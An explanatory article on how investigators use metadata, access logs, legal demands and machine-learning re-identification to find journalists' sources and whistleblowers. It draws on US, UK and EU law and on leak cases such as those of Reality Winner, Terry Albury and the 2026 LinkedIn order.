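# How metadata and machine learning can expose whistleblowers and journalists' sources

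## What metadata records and how it can lead to a source

Metadata is information about a communication or an action other than its content, such as who took part, when, where, for how long, and how much data moved. Examples include an itemised phone bill and an access log, which is a computer's record of who opened, searched for, copied or printed a file. Such records can show that two people were in contact even if nobody else read or overheard what they said. This makes them useful in a leak investigation, in which a state or an employer tries to find out who disclosed information without permission. Investigators usually obtain records, compare them or have software score them, rank the people who fit best, and then question someone or bring charges.

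The person they are looking for is often a journalist's confidential source, someone who gave information on the promise that their identity would stay secret. In a recommendation on press freedom, the Council of Europe (2000), an intergovernmental human-rights organisation, defines a source broadly as "any person who provides information to a journalist". A source need not be exposing wrongdoing. VOA, the US international broadcaster, notes that government workers also leak to gauge reactions or steer coverage.

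A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing, whether to an official channel, such as an inspector general, or to the press. Whistleblowers who go to a journalist also become sources, and a second set of legal protections then applies. Ananian Welsh et al. (2021), writing on Australian law, argue that source protection matters particularly when it is unclear whether whistleblower law covers the disclosure. In the United States, whistleblower law has large gaps. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures about illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority and specific dangers to public health or safety, but not mere disagreement with a policy, according to the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The Society of Environmental Journalists adds that the act does not protect employees of the intelligence agencies or the disclosure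 of properly classified information. For people in those positions, anonymity may be most of the protection they have.

Journalists promise secrecy because many sources would otherwise keep quiet. A source may be breaking a duty of confidence, or may expect dismissal or prosecution. In *Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights reasoned that without protection, sources may be deterred from helping the press inform the public. Exposing one source can therefore keep others from coming forward. Many legal systems protect the promise to some degree. Since 8 August 2025, European Union rules have in principle barred member states from forcing journalists to reveal sources, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

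A promise of confidentiality binds the journalist and the newsroom, but not the phone company that holds their call records. Court fights over reporters' records are largely about this gap. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Memorandum to Recommendation No. R (00) 7* (2000) already listed telephone call lists, records of computer communications, travel arrangements and bank statements among the things that can identify a source.

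### The records one tip leaves behind

The UK government describes communications data as the "who", "when", "where" and "how" of a communication. US law similarly separates content from non-content records. According to *A Review of the Department of Justice's Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, an email's body and subject line are content, but its addresses and time of sending are not. Non-content records also include the customer's name, billing details and card number, the device's identifying numbers, and the times at which someone signed on to an account. The same information can be classified differently depending on the system that handles it. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) gives the example of an internet address, which counts as metadata to an email program and as data to a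 router.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a water agency with 2,000 employees finds a report showing lead in the drinking water. She prints it, takes it out of the building, phones a reporter and later sends more material in several different ways.

| What the engineer does | What the record shows | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the report at work | Her account, the file, the time | Employer |
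| Prints it | Her account, the file, the time | Employer |
| Leaves through a badge-controlled door | Badge number, door, time | Employer or building operator |
| Phones the reporter | Both numbers, date, time, duration | Phone companies |
| Carries her phone to a meeting | Where the phone was, and when | Phone company, some technology firms |
| Emails from a private account | Both addresses, the time, her sign-on sessions | Email providers |
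| Writes to the reporter on Signal | Phone number, sign-up date, last activity | Signal |
| Posts a copy in the United States | A photograph of the envelope | Postal service |
| Sends the original text file | Identifying details embedded in the file | Anyone who receives the file |

Employers collect more of this data than many people expect. Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US non-profit that advises newsrooms and sources, warns that well-resourced organisations commonly log what staff do on work devices and networks, and that software an employer requires on a personal phone may log activity there too. Even opening a newspaper's tips page from the office can leave a record. Outside the workplace, telecom and technology companies hold data on where people are and whom they contact, and can pass it to leak investigators, according to O'Reilly's *Protecting Sources and Yourself*.

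No single organization has all the records of the engineer's week. The agency has a record of her printing the report, and her phone company has a record of the call she made that evening. Someone has to combine the two, so a state that can demand both is a much more dangerous opponent than most employers. A small employer may not need records at all. In a teaching exercise from Freedom of the Press Foundation, a restaurant worker texts a reporter about a manager's fraud. The restaurant is unlikely to get the phone records, but the boss can guess who the source is if only one worker had ever complained to them.

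End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. *What's a little leakage between friends?* (2018), a paper on private messaging systems, explains that it does not hide that the message exists, who sent it to whom, when, or how often. Companies vary in how much of this metadata they keep. WhatsApp encrypts messages by default but still exposes a variety of metadata, while Signal can hand over very little, according to a guide for people thinking of leaking by The Intercept (2025), a US news outlet. Even a service that stores almost nothing sends its data across networks that other people run. Observers may be able to use traffic analysis there, inferring who is communicating, or what they are doing, from the size and timing of encrypted data. For example, an observer may be able to tell a live call from a large file transfer, according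 to Cooper et al. (2013) in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*. Some protective tools try to hide this metadata as well as the content.

### Turning records into candidates

Contact records are easier to work with as an interaction graph, a network in which people or devices are points and each contact between two of them is a link. If the engineer phones the reporter and the reporter phones an editor, the graph has three points and two links. Each link is called a hop, so the reporter is one hop from the engineer and the editor is two.

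The links between people also carry details, such as when each contact happened and how long it lasted. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu, Monti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of phone data in which random codes replace the names. One subscriber receives a text, answers two minutes later, and after another 22 minutes calls a third person for 124 seconds. Re-identification means attaching a name to a record from which names were removed or never present, and a persistent habit can be enough to do it. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* gives an example from web browsing. It split ten hours of each person's browsing into two halves and compared a short "fingerprint" of each. The two matched for 60 percent of people with the shortest fingerprints tested and for 90 percent with the longest.

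An investigator who already has a list of names works mostly by elimination. An anonymity set is the group of people among whom the source cannot be told apart. If the investigator knows only that 40 of the water agency's employees opened the lead report, the set has 40 members. If six of them printed it, and the reporter's story shows a photograph of a printout, the set may shrink to six. If only one of those six phoned the reporter that week, one person remains. Elimination is faster when several files leak because, as The Intercept warns, the source may be the only person who opened all of them.

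The number of possible sources depends on which records the investigator has. The agency has no phone records, so it cannot narrow the set below six. Even a set of one can contain the wrong person. The engineer might have used a colleague's unlocked computer, or the real source might have photographed a printout left on a desk. Cooper et al. use the term misattribution for wrongly attributing one person's data or communications to another, and count it among the harms that network designers should guard against.

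### Three levels of automation

People can do this narrowing manually or use software for parts of it. The levels of automation differ in who or what sets the criteria for suspicion.

In a manual search, an investigator chooses what to look for, such as a reporter's number in a set of call records, and reads the results. Much of the evidence in past US leak prosecutions can be examined this way. In another guide for sources, The Intercept lists search and access logs from restricted databases, metadata of calls and texts, Google search histories, and messages that defendants had left on their phones, all of which an investigator can query or read without machine learning.

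With a fixed rule, whoever wrote the rule decides what gets flagged. The water agency might flag any account that prints more than 200 pages after eight in the evening. Insider-threat systems, which monitor an organisation's own staff for signs of theft, sabotage or leaking, can use such rules. The rule may be bad, but an employee flagged under it can at least learn what it was.

A trained classifier, one common type of learned model, learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases into groups, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The agency could give it the computer logs of 500 former employees, 20 of them labelled "leaked". The classifier would find what separates those 20 from the rest, then score current staff by how closely they resemble the 20. The scores depend heavily on the labels. In mass surveillance, as Verhelst and colleagues describe it, the label records whether an intelligence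 agency considers a person a threat, so the program learns to reproduce the agency's opinion, including its mistakes.

Other learned models compare individuals by similarity. They represent each person or text as an embedding, a list of numbers, and similar people or texts have embeddings that lie close together. Suppose a model turns the engineer's calls in March into the pair (0.80, 0.30), though real embeddings use many more numbers. In April it computes (0.79, 0.31) for one unnamed phone and (0.10, 0.90) for another. The first is about 0.01 away from her March pattern and the second about 0.92, so the first phone is more likely to be hers.

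Creţu and colleagues built a model of this type from the phone records of 43,606 subscribers. During training, they gave it two samples of one person's contacts from different periods and a sample from someone else, and adjusted it until the two from the same person lay closer together. To find a target, they ranked everyone else's embeddings by their distance from the target's. They chose the input measurements, such as features of each person's calling behaviour, but training determined how much each one counted. The experiment used research data, so it shows what someone holding such records could do but isn't evidence that a leak investigation has done it.

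A ranking always has somebody at the top, even if the source is not in the data. Two quantities help in judging how likely it is that a person with a flag or a high score is the source. The base rate is the share of a population that belongs to the group being sought. With one leaker among the water agency's 2,000 employees, it is 0.05 percent. The false positive rate is the share of people outside that group whom a system flags anyway. If the agency's software flags 20 of the 1,999 employees who leaked nothing, this rate is only about 1 percent, but the list contains 20 innocent people and at most one leaker.

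### From a pool of names to an interview

After CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published classified information in 2017, the Justice Department opened four leak investigations, according to its Office of the Inspector General. In two of them, prosecutors demanded non-content records for 2 members of Congress and 43 congressional staffers. Most of the staffers were included because they had received the information as part of their jobs, or might have had access to it. Prosecutors usually demanded their records because the articles appeared soon after that access.

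The records showed that one staffer had been in contact with the reporters during the relevant period. Based on this and an interview with a witness, investigators obtained search warrants and got the content of the staffer's emails. They also demanded records for a phone number and an email address associated with the staffer's spouse, because the couple appeared to use each other's accounts. Investigators then interviewed the staffer, who had since left Congress, and concluded that the staffer had probably not leaked the information.

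The metadata was accurate, but it probably pointed to the wrong person. It showed contact with reporters, which people who work in Congress can have for many reasons other than leaking. The department closed all four investigations without charging anyone with unauthorised disclosure.

One related inquiry did end in a conviction. Phone and email records from one of the four investigations showed that a journalist had communicated extensively with James Wolfe, the director of security at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The department then opened a separate investigation into him. In October 2018, Wolfe pleaded guilty to making a false statement to FBI agents about his repeated contacts with reporters.

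## How investigators obtain journalists' records

In the 2017 leak investigations, prosecutors got contact records from the companies that held them. A phone company has the same list of calls as the reporter but much less reason to protect a source. When a government gets records from the company, the reporter may not find out until a year later, or may never find out.

Some governments also make companies store everyone's records in case the police want them later, and intelligence services can copy data directly from networks. American cases best show how investigators obtain records, because newspapers and technology companies have fought several of them in court.

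### Subpoenas, orders and warrants

The main US law on records held by communications companies is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in a dispute over LinkedIn data, explains that the government needs stronger grounds to obtain more revealing records.

| Legal tool | What the company hands over | What the government needs |
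|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Basic account records, such as name, billing details, session times and lists of phone calls | No judge's approval in advance |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | Other non-content records, such as who messaged whom | A judge's approval, based on specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
| Search warrant | The content of messages | A judge's finding of probable cause |

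If federal prosecutors were looking for the water agency engineer, a subpoena to her phone company would show her call to the reporter. A 2703(d) order to her email provider would show that she wrote to the reporter that night. Prosecutors would need a warrant only to read the email, and the records they already had would make that largely unnecessary. The Supreme Court has noted that the showing for a 2703(d) order "falls well short of the probable cause required for a warrant".

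Non-content records also include a wide range of data. A magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia held in *In re* (2011), part of the WikiLeaks investigation, that they include the internet addresses at both ends of a connection and the volume of data transferred. Traffic analysis relies on this kind of data.

A company may tell its customer about a demand unless a court, at the government's request, issues a nondisclosure order forbidding this for a set time. The court must issue the order if it finds reason to believe that telling the customer would cause certain harms, such as endangering someone's life, according to *D.C. Circuit Limits Scope of Non-Disclosure Orders Under the Stored Communications Act*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. One magistrate judge approved a year-long order that prosecutors could attach to any future subpoena in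 the same investigation. X, formerly Twitter, objected, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington limited that practice.

Many customers would not be told even without a nondisclosure order. According to the ACLU, the government does not have to notify them when it seeks non-content records. LinkedIn's policy is to tell members unless a law or court forbids it, but the major US mobile carriers don't notify their customers. Courts have also read the act as giving an express right to challenge a 2703(d) order only to the company. The journalist therefore depends on the company deciding that a legal challenge is worth the expense.

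Outsiders can't easily check how often this happens. In the dispute over the WikiLeaks records, the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit found no First Amendment right to see 2703(d) orders at that early stage of an investigation, according to Justia's case summary, *In re* (2013). The court covers Virginia and neighbouring states, where many national-security cases begin.

### The Associated Press seizure and the Justice Department's rules

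In May 2013 the Justice Department told the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, that it had secretly obtained about two months of its phone records. The records covered more than 20 lines, including some reporters' personal phones and numbers at offices in New York, Washington and Hartford where more than 100 journalists worked. Investigators wanted to know who had told the AP about a CIA operation against a bomb plot in Yemen. They compared the call records with other evidence and identified a former FBI bomb technician, who pleaded guilty that September. The seizure also gave the government the call records of journalists who had nothing to do with the story.

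The Justice Department has its own regulation on when prosecutors may seek journalists' records. After the protests, it tightened the regulation in 2014 and 2015, making advance notice to the news organisation the normal practice. In 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland barred prosecutors, with narrow exceptions, from using subpoenas or court orders to get the records of journalists who were gathering news. The department added the ban to its regulation in 2022.

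His successor, Pam Bondi, reversed the policy on 25 April 2025. In her decision, she singled out *New York Times* and *Washington Post* stories about intelligence assessments of a Venezuelan gang, according to *FOIA shows DOJ's rollback of media protections was based on a lie* (Harper, 2026). Harper, who works for Freedom of the Press Foundation, argues that an FBI search of a *Post* reporter's home in January 2026 was a direct result of the reversal. The search came after the reversal, which is consistent with her claim but does not prove it.

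The present regulation still has limits. *The Subpoena Detective* (Bower, 2026), a report of a court hearing, quotes its main provisions. Prosecutors should first make "all reasonable attempts" to get the information elsewhere, and should give journalists timely notice when seeking their phone records. But the attorney general can withhold notice if it would pose a substantial threat to the investigation, risk grave harm to national security or create an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In leak cases, the attorney general may authorise subpoenas and 2703(d) orders once the head of the affected agency certifies that the leak caused significant harm and that the information was properly classified.

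This leaves the decision on a subpoena to a political appointee whose own government wants the source found. A later attorney general can also rewrite the regulation, as Bondi did. The PRESS Act would have written similar protections into statute, but it stalled in the Senate after passing the House of Representatives in January 2024.

### The LinkedIn order

In September 2025 *The New York Times* published an article about a failed 2019 mission in which US Navy SEALs killed several unarmed North Koreans. The freelancer Matthew Cole and the *Times* reporter Dave Philipps wrote it, and Julian E. Barnes, Adam Entous and Eric Schmitt contributed reporting. The Justice Department then obtained a 2703(d) order for the LinkedIn records of all five journalists, according to court filings described in the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *New York Times reporters’ LinkedIn profiles targeted in leak investigation*.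 Most of the filings are still under seal, so the exact date of the order isn't public.

The order required LinkedIn to produce a record of every message and connection invitation that the five accounts had sent or received over 18 months. Each record was to include the sender, the recipient, the date and the time, but not the text. LinkedIn records are unusually useful for finding a source because an account usually comes with a name, an employer and a job title, whereas an investigator with a phone number still has to find out whose it is. Invitations can also show that a reporter tried to reach someone who never replied.

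A one-year nondisclosure order barred LinkedIn from telling the reporters about the demand. The company asked the court to cancel or narrow the demand, and to let it inform one lawyer for the *Times*. A magistrate judge refused, and so did District Judge Elizabeth Hanes. On 8 June 2026 LinkedIn appealed to the Fourth Circuit. It argued that a company must be able to defend its users' privacy, especially when they don't know about the demand.

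Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X supported LinkedIn, warning that the outcome would affect every provider covered by the act. The ACLU argued that a court must weigh the intrusion on the people in the records, not only the burden on the company of producing them. It added that a challenge after the records are handed over would come too late, because investigators can't unlearn a name. At the hearing on 15 September, the judges worried that the demand could expose sources unrelated to the investigation, according to Raw Story's *Secret DOJ push for reporter’s LinkedIn data alarms federal judges* (2026).

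The three judges ruled unanimously on 10 November 2026 that the order was "substantially overbroad". It would have exposed every confidential source the reporters had dealt with on LinkedIn over 18 months, when they had worked on nearly 1,000 stories. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson III wrote that, along with any sources who mattered to the investigation, the order would "inevitably sweep in every other confidential source".

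The appeals court limited the order but refused LinkedIn's request to quash (cancel) it, according to an Associated Press account that Buchanan (2026) republished in *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*. The article under investigation had revealed classified information about a top-secret military operation, and the judges accepted that the government has a duty to protect such information. Wilkinson wrote that the district court had been right to give investigators considerable latitude, but that this latitude was "not infinite".

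The case then went back to Hanes. She must narrow the order and weigh national security against the protection of a free press, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (2026). The committee filed a brief in the case, and its president, Bruce Brown, expects the opinion to become one of the leading ones in the field.

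The ruling probably protects the reporters' other sources more than it protects the person who talked about the SEAL mission. If Hanes limits the order to contacts with people who knew about the mission, in the months before publication, the records would leave out someone who messaged Philipps about an unrelated story. They would still include the source for the SEAL story, if that person used LinkedIn, and the list would be much shorter.

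### Phone records of reporters and their relatives

AT&T, like LinkedIn, received a demand in the SEAL investigation. In an email of 12 November 2026, a federal prosecutor told Cole's lawyers that the department had sought subscriber information and toll records (lists of calls) for what it believed was his mobile number. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation* dates the demand to 10 November 2025. That date is an inference from the prosecutor's mention of an order that had expired on 10 November 2026, which was probably a one-year nondisclosure order.

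If the date is right, the department went to Cole's phone company three months before it demanded anything from him. In February 2026 it subpoenaed him to testify and hand over two years of notes, and he is fighting the subpoena. The public filings don't show whether AT&T complied. A *Times* spokesman said the disclosure suggested that the department was breaking its own rules on leak investigations.

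In July 2026 the department moved much faster. On 8 and 9 July the *Times* reported that President Trump had flown home from a summit in Turkey on an older plane because the Secret Service had security concerns about his new one, a gift from Qatar. On the evening of 10 July, FBI agents went to the homes of Barnes, Schmitt and a third reporter, Eric Lipton, and served them with subpoenas to testify before a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence before criminal charges are brought. The agents tried but failed to serve two other reporters, Adam Goldman and Tyler Pager. Barnes and Schmitt were also among the five reporters in the LinkedIn order.

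A week later, the department revealed that it had also subpoenaed phone companies for the call and text records of numbers it associated with the five. It had issued the subpoenas on 10, 14 and 16 July, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporters’ phone records sought in secret DOJ subpoenas* (2026). Two of them covered records going back to 1 January, more than six months before the articles. Lawyers for the *Times* wrote that the department wanted to "forage for information about the Journalists' source relationships more broadly", according to Associated Press' *Officials sought phone records of NYT journalists and their relatives* (2026). The department replied that the reporters were not its targets and that it had followed its rules.

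Three of the numbers belonged to one reporter's mother and two reporters' spouses. The mother is a mental health professional with confidential clients, and one spouse is the general counsel of a law firm. The department blamed a law enforcement database that had linked the numbers to the reporters, according to AsiaOne's *Officials sought phone records of NYT journalists and their relatives* (2026). In court, prosecutor Sean Buckley instead blamed publicly available databases, according to NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026). Either way, a wrong link in a database nearly gave investigators a therapist's call records, which shows that misattribution can happen when investigators collect records as well as when they interpret them.

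The *Times* asked a federal court in New York to quash all the subpoenas, and Judge Arun Subramanian heard the case on 23 July. New York is in the Second Circuit, where reporters have more protection than in the federal appeals circuit that covers Virginia. In the Second Circuit, the government must show, among other things, that it cannot get the information from anyone else. According to Bower, Buckley conceded that the government could not yet show this because it had not finished its other inquiries.

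The nondisclosure order was also flawed. On 14 July, prosecutor Kevin Sullivan swore that the investigation was not public, although the department had confirmed it to the *Times* three days earlier. His application did not mention that the records were linked to a journalist. A magistrate judge granted the order the next day without the facts needed to question it. Sullivan admitted in court that his sworn statement was incorrect.

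Buckley argued that the attorney general's approval allowed prosecutors to set aside the protections for journalists. Subramanian was not persuaded and said he would quash the subpoenas unless the government withdrew them. After a short recess, Buckley withdrew them. According to Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister (2026), in *Trump administration admits legal errors and withdraws subpoenas of 3 NYT reporters*, the department then accused the judge of keeping evidence in a national-security investigation from a grand jury.

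Because the government withdrew the subpoenas, Judge Subramanian never had to rule on them. The government can issue new ones after further inquiries, but he kept jurisdiction over any that concern these reporters. His scrutiny continued despite the withdrawal, and *Trump defends New York Times subpoenas as judge seeks internal DOJ communications* (Deese, 2026) reports that he ordered prosecutors to produce internal communications. The Justice Department had meanwhile asked the phone companies to hold back the records, so the objection came in time. This was possible because the department told the newspaper's lawyers on 17 July, which it had not done in Cole's case.

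Buckley also noted that the appeals courts disagree. In *Sterling* (2013), the Fourth Circuit rejected the protection that the Second Circuit recognises. Prosecutors investigating a national leak may be able to bring the case in either circuit, which gives them a reason to prefer Virginia, in the Fourth. The LinkedIn opinion weakens that advantage, at least for demands that cover far more than the story under investigation.

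### Warrants for devices and accounts

Prosecutors need a warrant to obtain content, and a judge can refuse to issue one. In 2026 the Justice Department applied for warrants covering the YouTube accounts of the journalists Don Lemon and Georgia Fort, along with phone records linked to figures in a church protest. Magistrate Judge John Docherty rejected all five applications, according to *Federal Judge Rejects Trump DOJ Search Warrants* (Combs, 2026). He faulted prosecutors for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that restricts searches for journalists' work materials.

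A judge approved the search of *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson's home on 14 January 2026. Harper connects her case with the 2025 policy change. FBI agents seized several devices while investigating a government contractor, and Natanson and the *Post* asked for everything back. According to *Natanson search opinion and order* (2026), the government proposed that a separate team of its own lawyers filter out protected material. In February, a magistrate judge decided that the court would look through the material first and return whatever was irrelevant.

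The court's reasoning relied on numbers, as in the LinkedIn case. The relevant documents might be "as few as a handful", compared with more than a thousand irrelevant ones from her reporting, according to an extract in the legal blog post *E.D.Va.: WaPo reporter’s SW was overbroad and 1A protected*. A seized device can expose even more sources than a company's records because it holds the messages themselves, often going back years.

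### Stored records and direct access

A subpoena is useful only if somebody kept the records. In Britain, ministers can use the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to make companies store communications data for up to 12 months, including data about people who aren't suspected of anything. Police who want to use such data to identify a journalist's source need approval from a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, unless there is an imminent threat to life. The European Union's Court of Justice has been more restrictive. In 2014 it struck down an EU law that required general retention of communications data. It has since allowed governments to order the storage of everyone's traffic and location data only for a limited time and only when they face a serious threat to national security, with somewhat looser rules for internet addresses.

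Such rules work only if officers follow them. Australia required companies to keep metadata for two years, and required agencies to get a special warrant before searching it for a journalist's source. In April 2017 the Australian Federal Police admitted that an officer had obtained a reporter's call records without this warrant. The officer was able to do so because the records were already stored and there was a routine way to request them.

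Intelligence services can also collect metadata in bulk from the cables that carry internet traffic. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception system lacked adequate safeguards. It also found that the system violated press freedom because analysts could use search terms connected to a journalist without prior approval from a judge or another independent body.

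The fullest public account of police and intelligence services pursuing journalists' sources in the UK concerns Northern Ireland. Trevor Birney and Barry McCaffrey made a 2017 documentary about the 1994 murder of six men in a Loughinisland pub, drawing on a leaked document from the police watchdog. Police arrested both journalists in August 2018, and a court later found the search warrants unlawful. They then complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears claims of unlawful surveillance.

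On 17 December 2024 the tribunal ruled that a covert surveillance operation in 2018 had also been unlawful. The chief constable at the time had approved it to see whether the two men would contact their suspected source after their release. The tribunal awarded each man £4,000. It also found that London's Metropolitan Police in 2012 and the Police Service of Northern Ireland in 2013 had unlawfully obtained phone data. The journalists learned of these earlier operations only because their case forced the police to disclose documents, and few of the people whose records police collect will ever bring such a case.

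The Northern Ireland force then commissioned a wider review from the barrister Angus McCullough, who reported in September 2025. He found further unlawful attempts to identify journalists' sources, but concluded that such surveillance was not widespread or systemic. He also criticised the force's practice of checking journalists' phone numbers against calls on its own phone system. An employer can do this without going to a court or a phone company, because the phones are its own. Also in September 2025, MI5, the domestic intelligence service, conceded that it had unlawfully obtained the communications data of Vincent Kearney, a former BBC journalist in Northern Ireland, in 2006 and 2009.

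The European Union's ban on forcing journalists to reveal sources is in Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act. The article also forbids member states to search or intercept journalists in order to find sources, or to put spyware on their devices. A state can depart from the ban on compelled disclosure, searches and interception if:

- a law provides for the measure;
- an overriding public interest justifies it in the particular case;
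- the measure is proportionate; and
- a judge or another independent authority has approved it beforehand, or soon afterwards in an urgent case.

Spyware is subject to further conditions, including a list of serious crimes.

This is stricter than the American regulation because a minister doesn't make the decision. It is less clear how far the article covers metadata. It protects people who may know a source through their "regular or professional relationship" with a news organisation, which describes an editor's assistant better than a phone company. Courts will have to decide how far that protection extends and how much discretion governments keep in national-security cases, since the EU treaties leave responsibility for national security with member states.

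### Why breadth matters more when software reads the records

A very broad set of records can be a nuisance for an investigator who reads them by hand. An investigator looking for the source of one article will probably start with records from the weeks before publication and ignore most of the rest.

Software removes most of that limit. Suppose the five reporters had exchanged LinkedIn messages or invitations with 2,000 people over the 18 months. A program could check each person against each of the roughly 1,000 stories, or two million combinations, and list everyone whose contacts with the reporters clustered shortly before a story about their own employer. An investigation of one leak could therefore give the government possible sources for hundreds of others. Many of these people would be innocent. If only one combination in 1,000 looked suspicious by chance, the program would produce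 2,000 false leads.

Longer records also give software a better picture of each person's normal behaviour, which Creţu and colleagues' model needed to recognise subscribers. Records from separate demands are more useful together, because the same reporter's LinkedIn messages and phone calls can fill gaps in each other. The public record does not show that the Justice Department analysed, or planned to analyse, any of these records with machine learning.

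No known ruling on a journalist's records has depended on this kind of analysis. The Fourth Circuit came close when Wilkinson wrote that judges should not approve a request merely because the records are "logistically feasible to compile", but that concerns how easily a company can collect the data, not what the government can learn from it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone companies' location logs but left ordinary call records under the weaker rules. It was concerned that the location logs cover everyone and let police look back cheaply over years of movements.

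European courts have gone further, in cases that were not about leak investigations. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights recognised that bulk metadata can reveal a person's social network and patterns of communication. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse their stored data automatically. It held that such analysis can intrude on people's rights beyond the original collection, because it can produce new knowledge about them. Under the ruling, police need stronger grounds when a law lets them use more data or more powerful methods. An American court that applied that reasoning to a 2703(d) order would have to consider what the government planned to do with the records as well as how many it wanted.

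## Comparing access logs with contact records

Most leak prosecutions on the public record needed far simpler analysis than the kind that worried the German court. Investigators list everyone who opened the leaked document and everyone who was in contact with the reporter, then check who is on both lists. Either list may be long, but few people happen to be on both, because opening a particular file and writing to a particular newspaper are each fairly rare.

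### The arithmetic of overlapping lists

Suppose a newspaper publishes three documents from an agency with 10,000 employees, and the access logs show that 200 people opened each one. That is 2 percent of the staff per document. Suppose also that access is independent, meaning that someone who opened one of the documents is no more likely than anyone else to have opened another. The expected number of uninvolved employees who opened all three is then

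10,000 × 0.02³ = 0.08

One document leaves about 200 candidates and two leave about 4. With three, investigators will usually find the source and nobody else.

The same calculation is easier to extend to several documents in bits. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so picking one person out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Learning that the source is among the 2 percent who opened a document provides log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Three such documents provide 16.9 bits, which is more than the 13.3 needed.

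Contact records add to the total in the same way. If 1 percent of the staff had any contact with the newspaper, knowing that the source is one of them provides 6.6 bits of information. Combining the contact list with the access log for one document gives 12.3 bits, which leaves about two uninvolved people. Adding the log for a second document reduces the expected number of uninvolved people to 0.04.

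Real access is not independent, because people open files for their work and colleagues do the same work. Suppose all three documents concern one subject, handled by a division of 250 people. Each document still has 200 readers, but 180 come from the division and 20 from the rest of the agency. Any member of the division then has a 72 percent chance of having opened any one document.

| Documents compared | People expected on every list, if access is independent | People expected on every list, if one division does most of the reading |
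|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | 130 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 93 |

The first document still provides 5.6 bits, but the second adds only 0.6 and the third 0.5. An investigator who multiplied the percentages would be wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Contact with the newspaper is also correlated with access to the documents, since a reporter who covers the division's subject will know people who work there. If a tenth of the 93 have been in touch with the newspaper, about nine people remain, and at most one of them is the source.

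A set of documents on unrelated subjects is much more revealing, because few jobs require all of them. A document that the suspect had no work reason to open is also much more revealing.

If a list has only one name on it, its reliability depends on how many uninvolved people would match by chance. For example, if there is a one in ten chance that the real source never appears in the logs, perhaps because they used someone else's account, a lone name belongs to the wrong person about 1 percent of the time when the expected number of chance matches is 0.08, and 10 percent of the time when it is 1.

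### Reality Winner and Terry Albury

In 2017 a news organisation published a secret National Security Agency (NSA) report on Russian attempts to hack US election officials. The Intercept's *The Metadata Trap*, which reconstructs leak cases from court filings, explains how the FBI found the source. Six people had printed the report. Investigators searched their work computers and found that only one of them, Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the news organisation. She later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to just over five years in prison.

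She stood out because of an email she had sent from her private Gmail account, which asked for the transcript of a podcast episode and had nothing to do with the leak. Any of the other five would have looked just as suspicious if they had sent the same message.

The news organisation was reportedly The Intercept, and critics blamed it for exposing her. It had shown the government a copy of the report with a visible crease, which suggested that someone had printed it. The Intercept replies that her printing and email history alone would have made her the prime suspect. That is probably right, although the crease gave investigators a reason to start with the people who had printed the report, presumably a shorter list than everyone who had opened it. The filings describe no machine learning, which would have been of little use with only six names to check.

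The FBI then used court orders and warrants to get data from Google, Facebook, Twitter, AT&T and Dropbox, and searched her phone. Its browser history showed that she had looked at the outlet's tips page on the evening of the day she printed the report. This was stronger evidence than the podcast email, but investigators got it only after the two short lists had led them to her.

Terry Albury, an FBI agent in Minneapolis, could be identified from access logs alone. After a news organisation, again reportedly The Intercept, published 27 documents, the FBI found that one of them had been opened by 16 people. It searched their work computers and found that Albury's had been used to open more than two-thirds of the published documents. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to four years in prison.

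The comparison could point to Albury even though he hadn't opened every document, so a source can't escape it by getting a few files some other way. Its weakness, as in the table above, is that Albury's share would mean much less if several of the other 15 people had also opened half of the documents. The Intercept's account gives no totals for them.

An employee who reads a great deal will have opened many leaked documents whether or not they leaked any, so it also helps to check what proportion of the documents they opened was leaked. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, had printed 32 documents and that a news organisation had published at least 17 of them. Heavy reading would not easily explain such a high proportion.

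The logs on Albury's computer were also detailed enough for the FBI to reconstruct each step he took. On 10 May 2016 he opened two classified documents, pasted screenshots into an unsaved Word file, pasted 11 more into an Excel file, and printed the Excel file at 5:29 p.m. without saving it. Workplace cameras later filmed him photographing his screen, which leaves no entry in a file log. None of this evidence, as the filings describe it, came from a machine-learning model.

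### James Wolfe and Natalie Edwards

Access logs are less useful when the suspect's job gives them access to nearly everything. James Wolfe, the Senate committee's security director, would have been on almost any list of people with access because he looked after its classified material. The evidence against him was mainly about his contact with journalists.

During that investigation, the Justice Department seized years of *New York Times* reporter Ali Watkins's phone and email records. It wanted to know who had helped her with an earlier BuzzFeed News article about Russian spies who tried to recruit a former adviser to Donald Trump. The records came from Google and Verizon and went back to her time as an undergraduate. According to EFF, a US digital-rights group, investigators did not obtain the content of her messages, and Watkins learned of the seizure afterwards from a letter.

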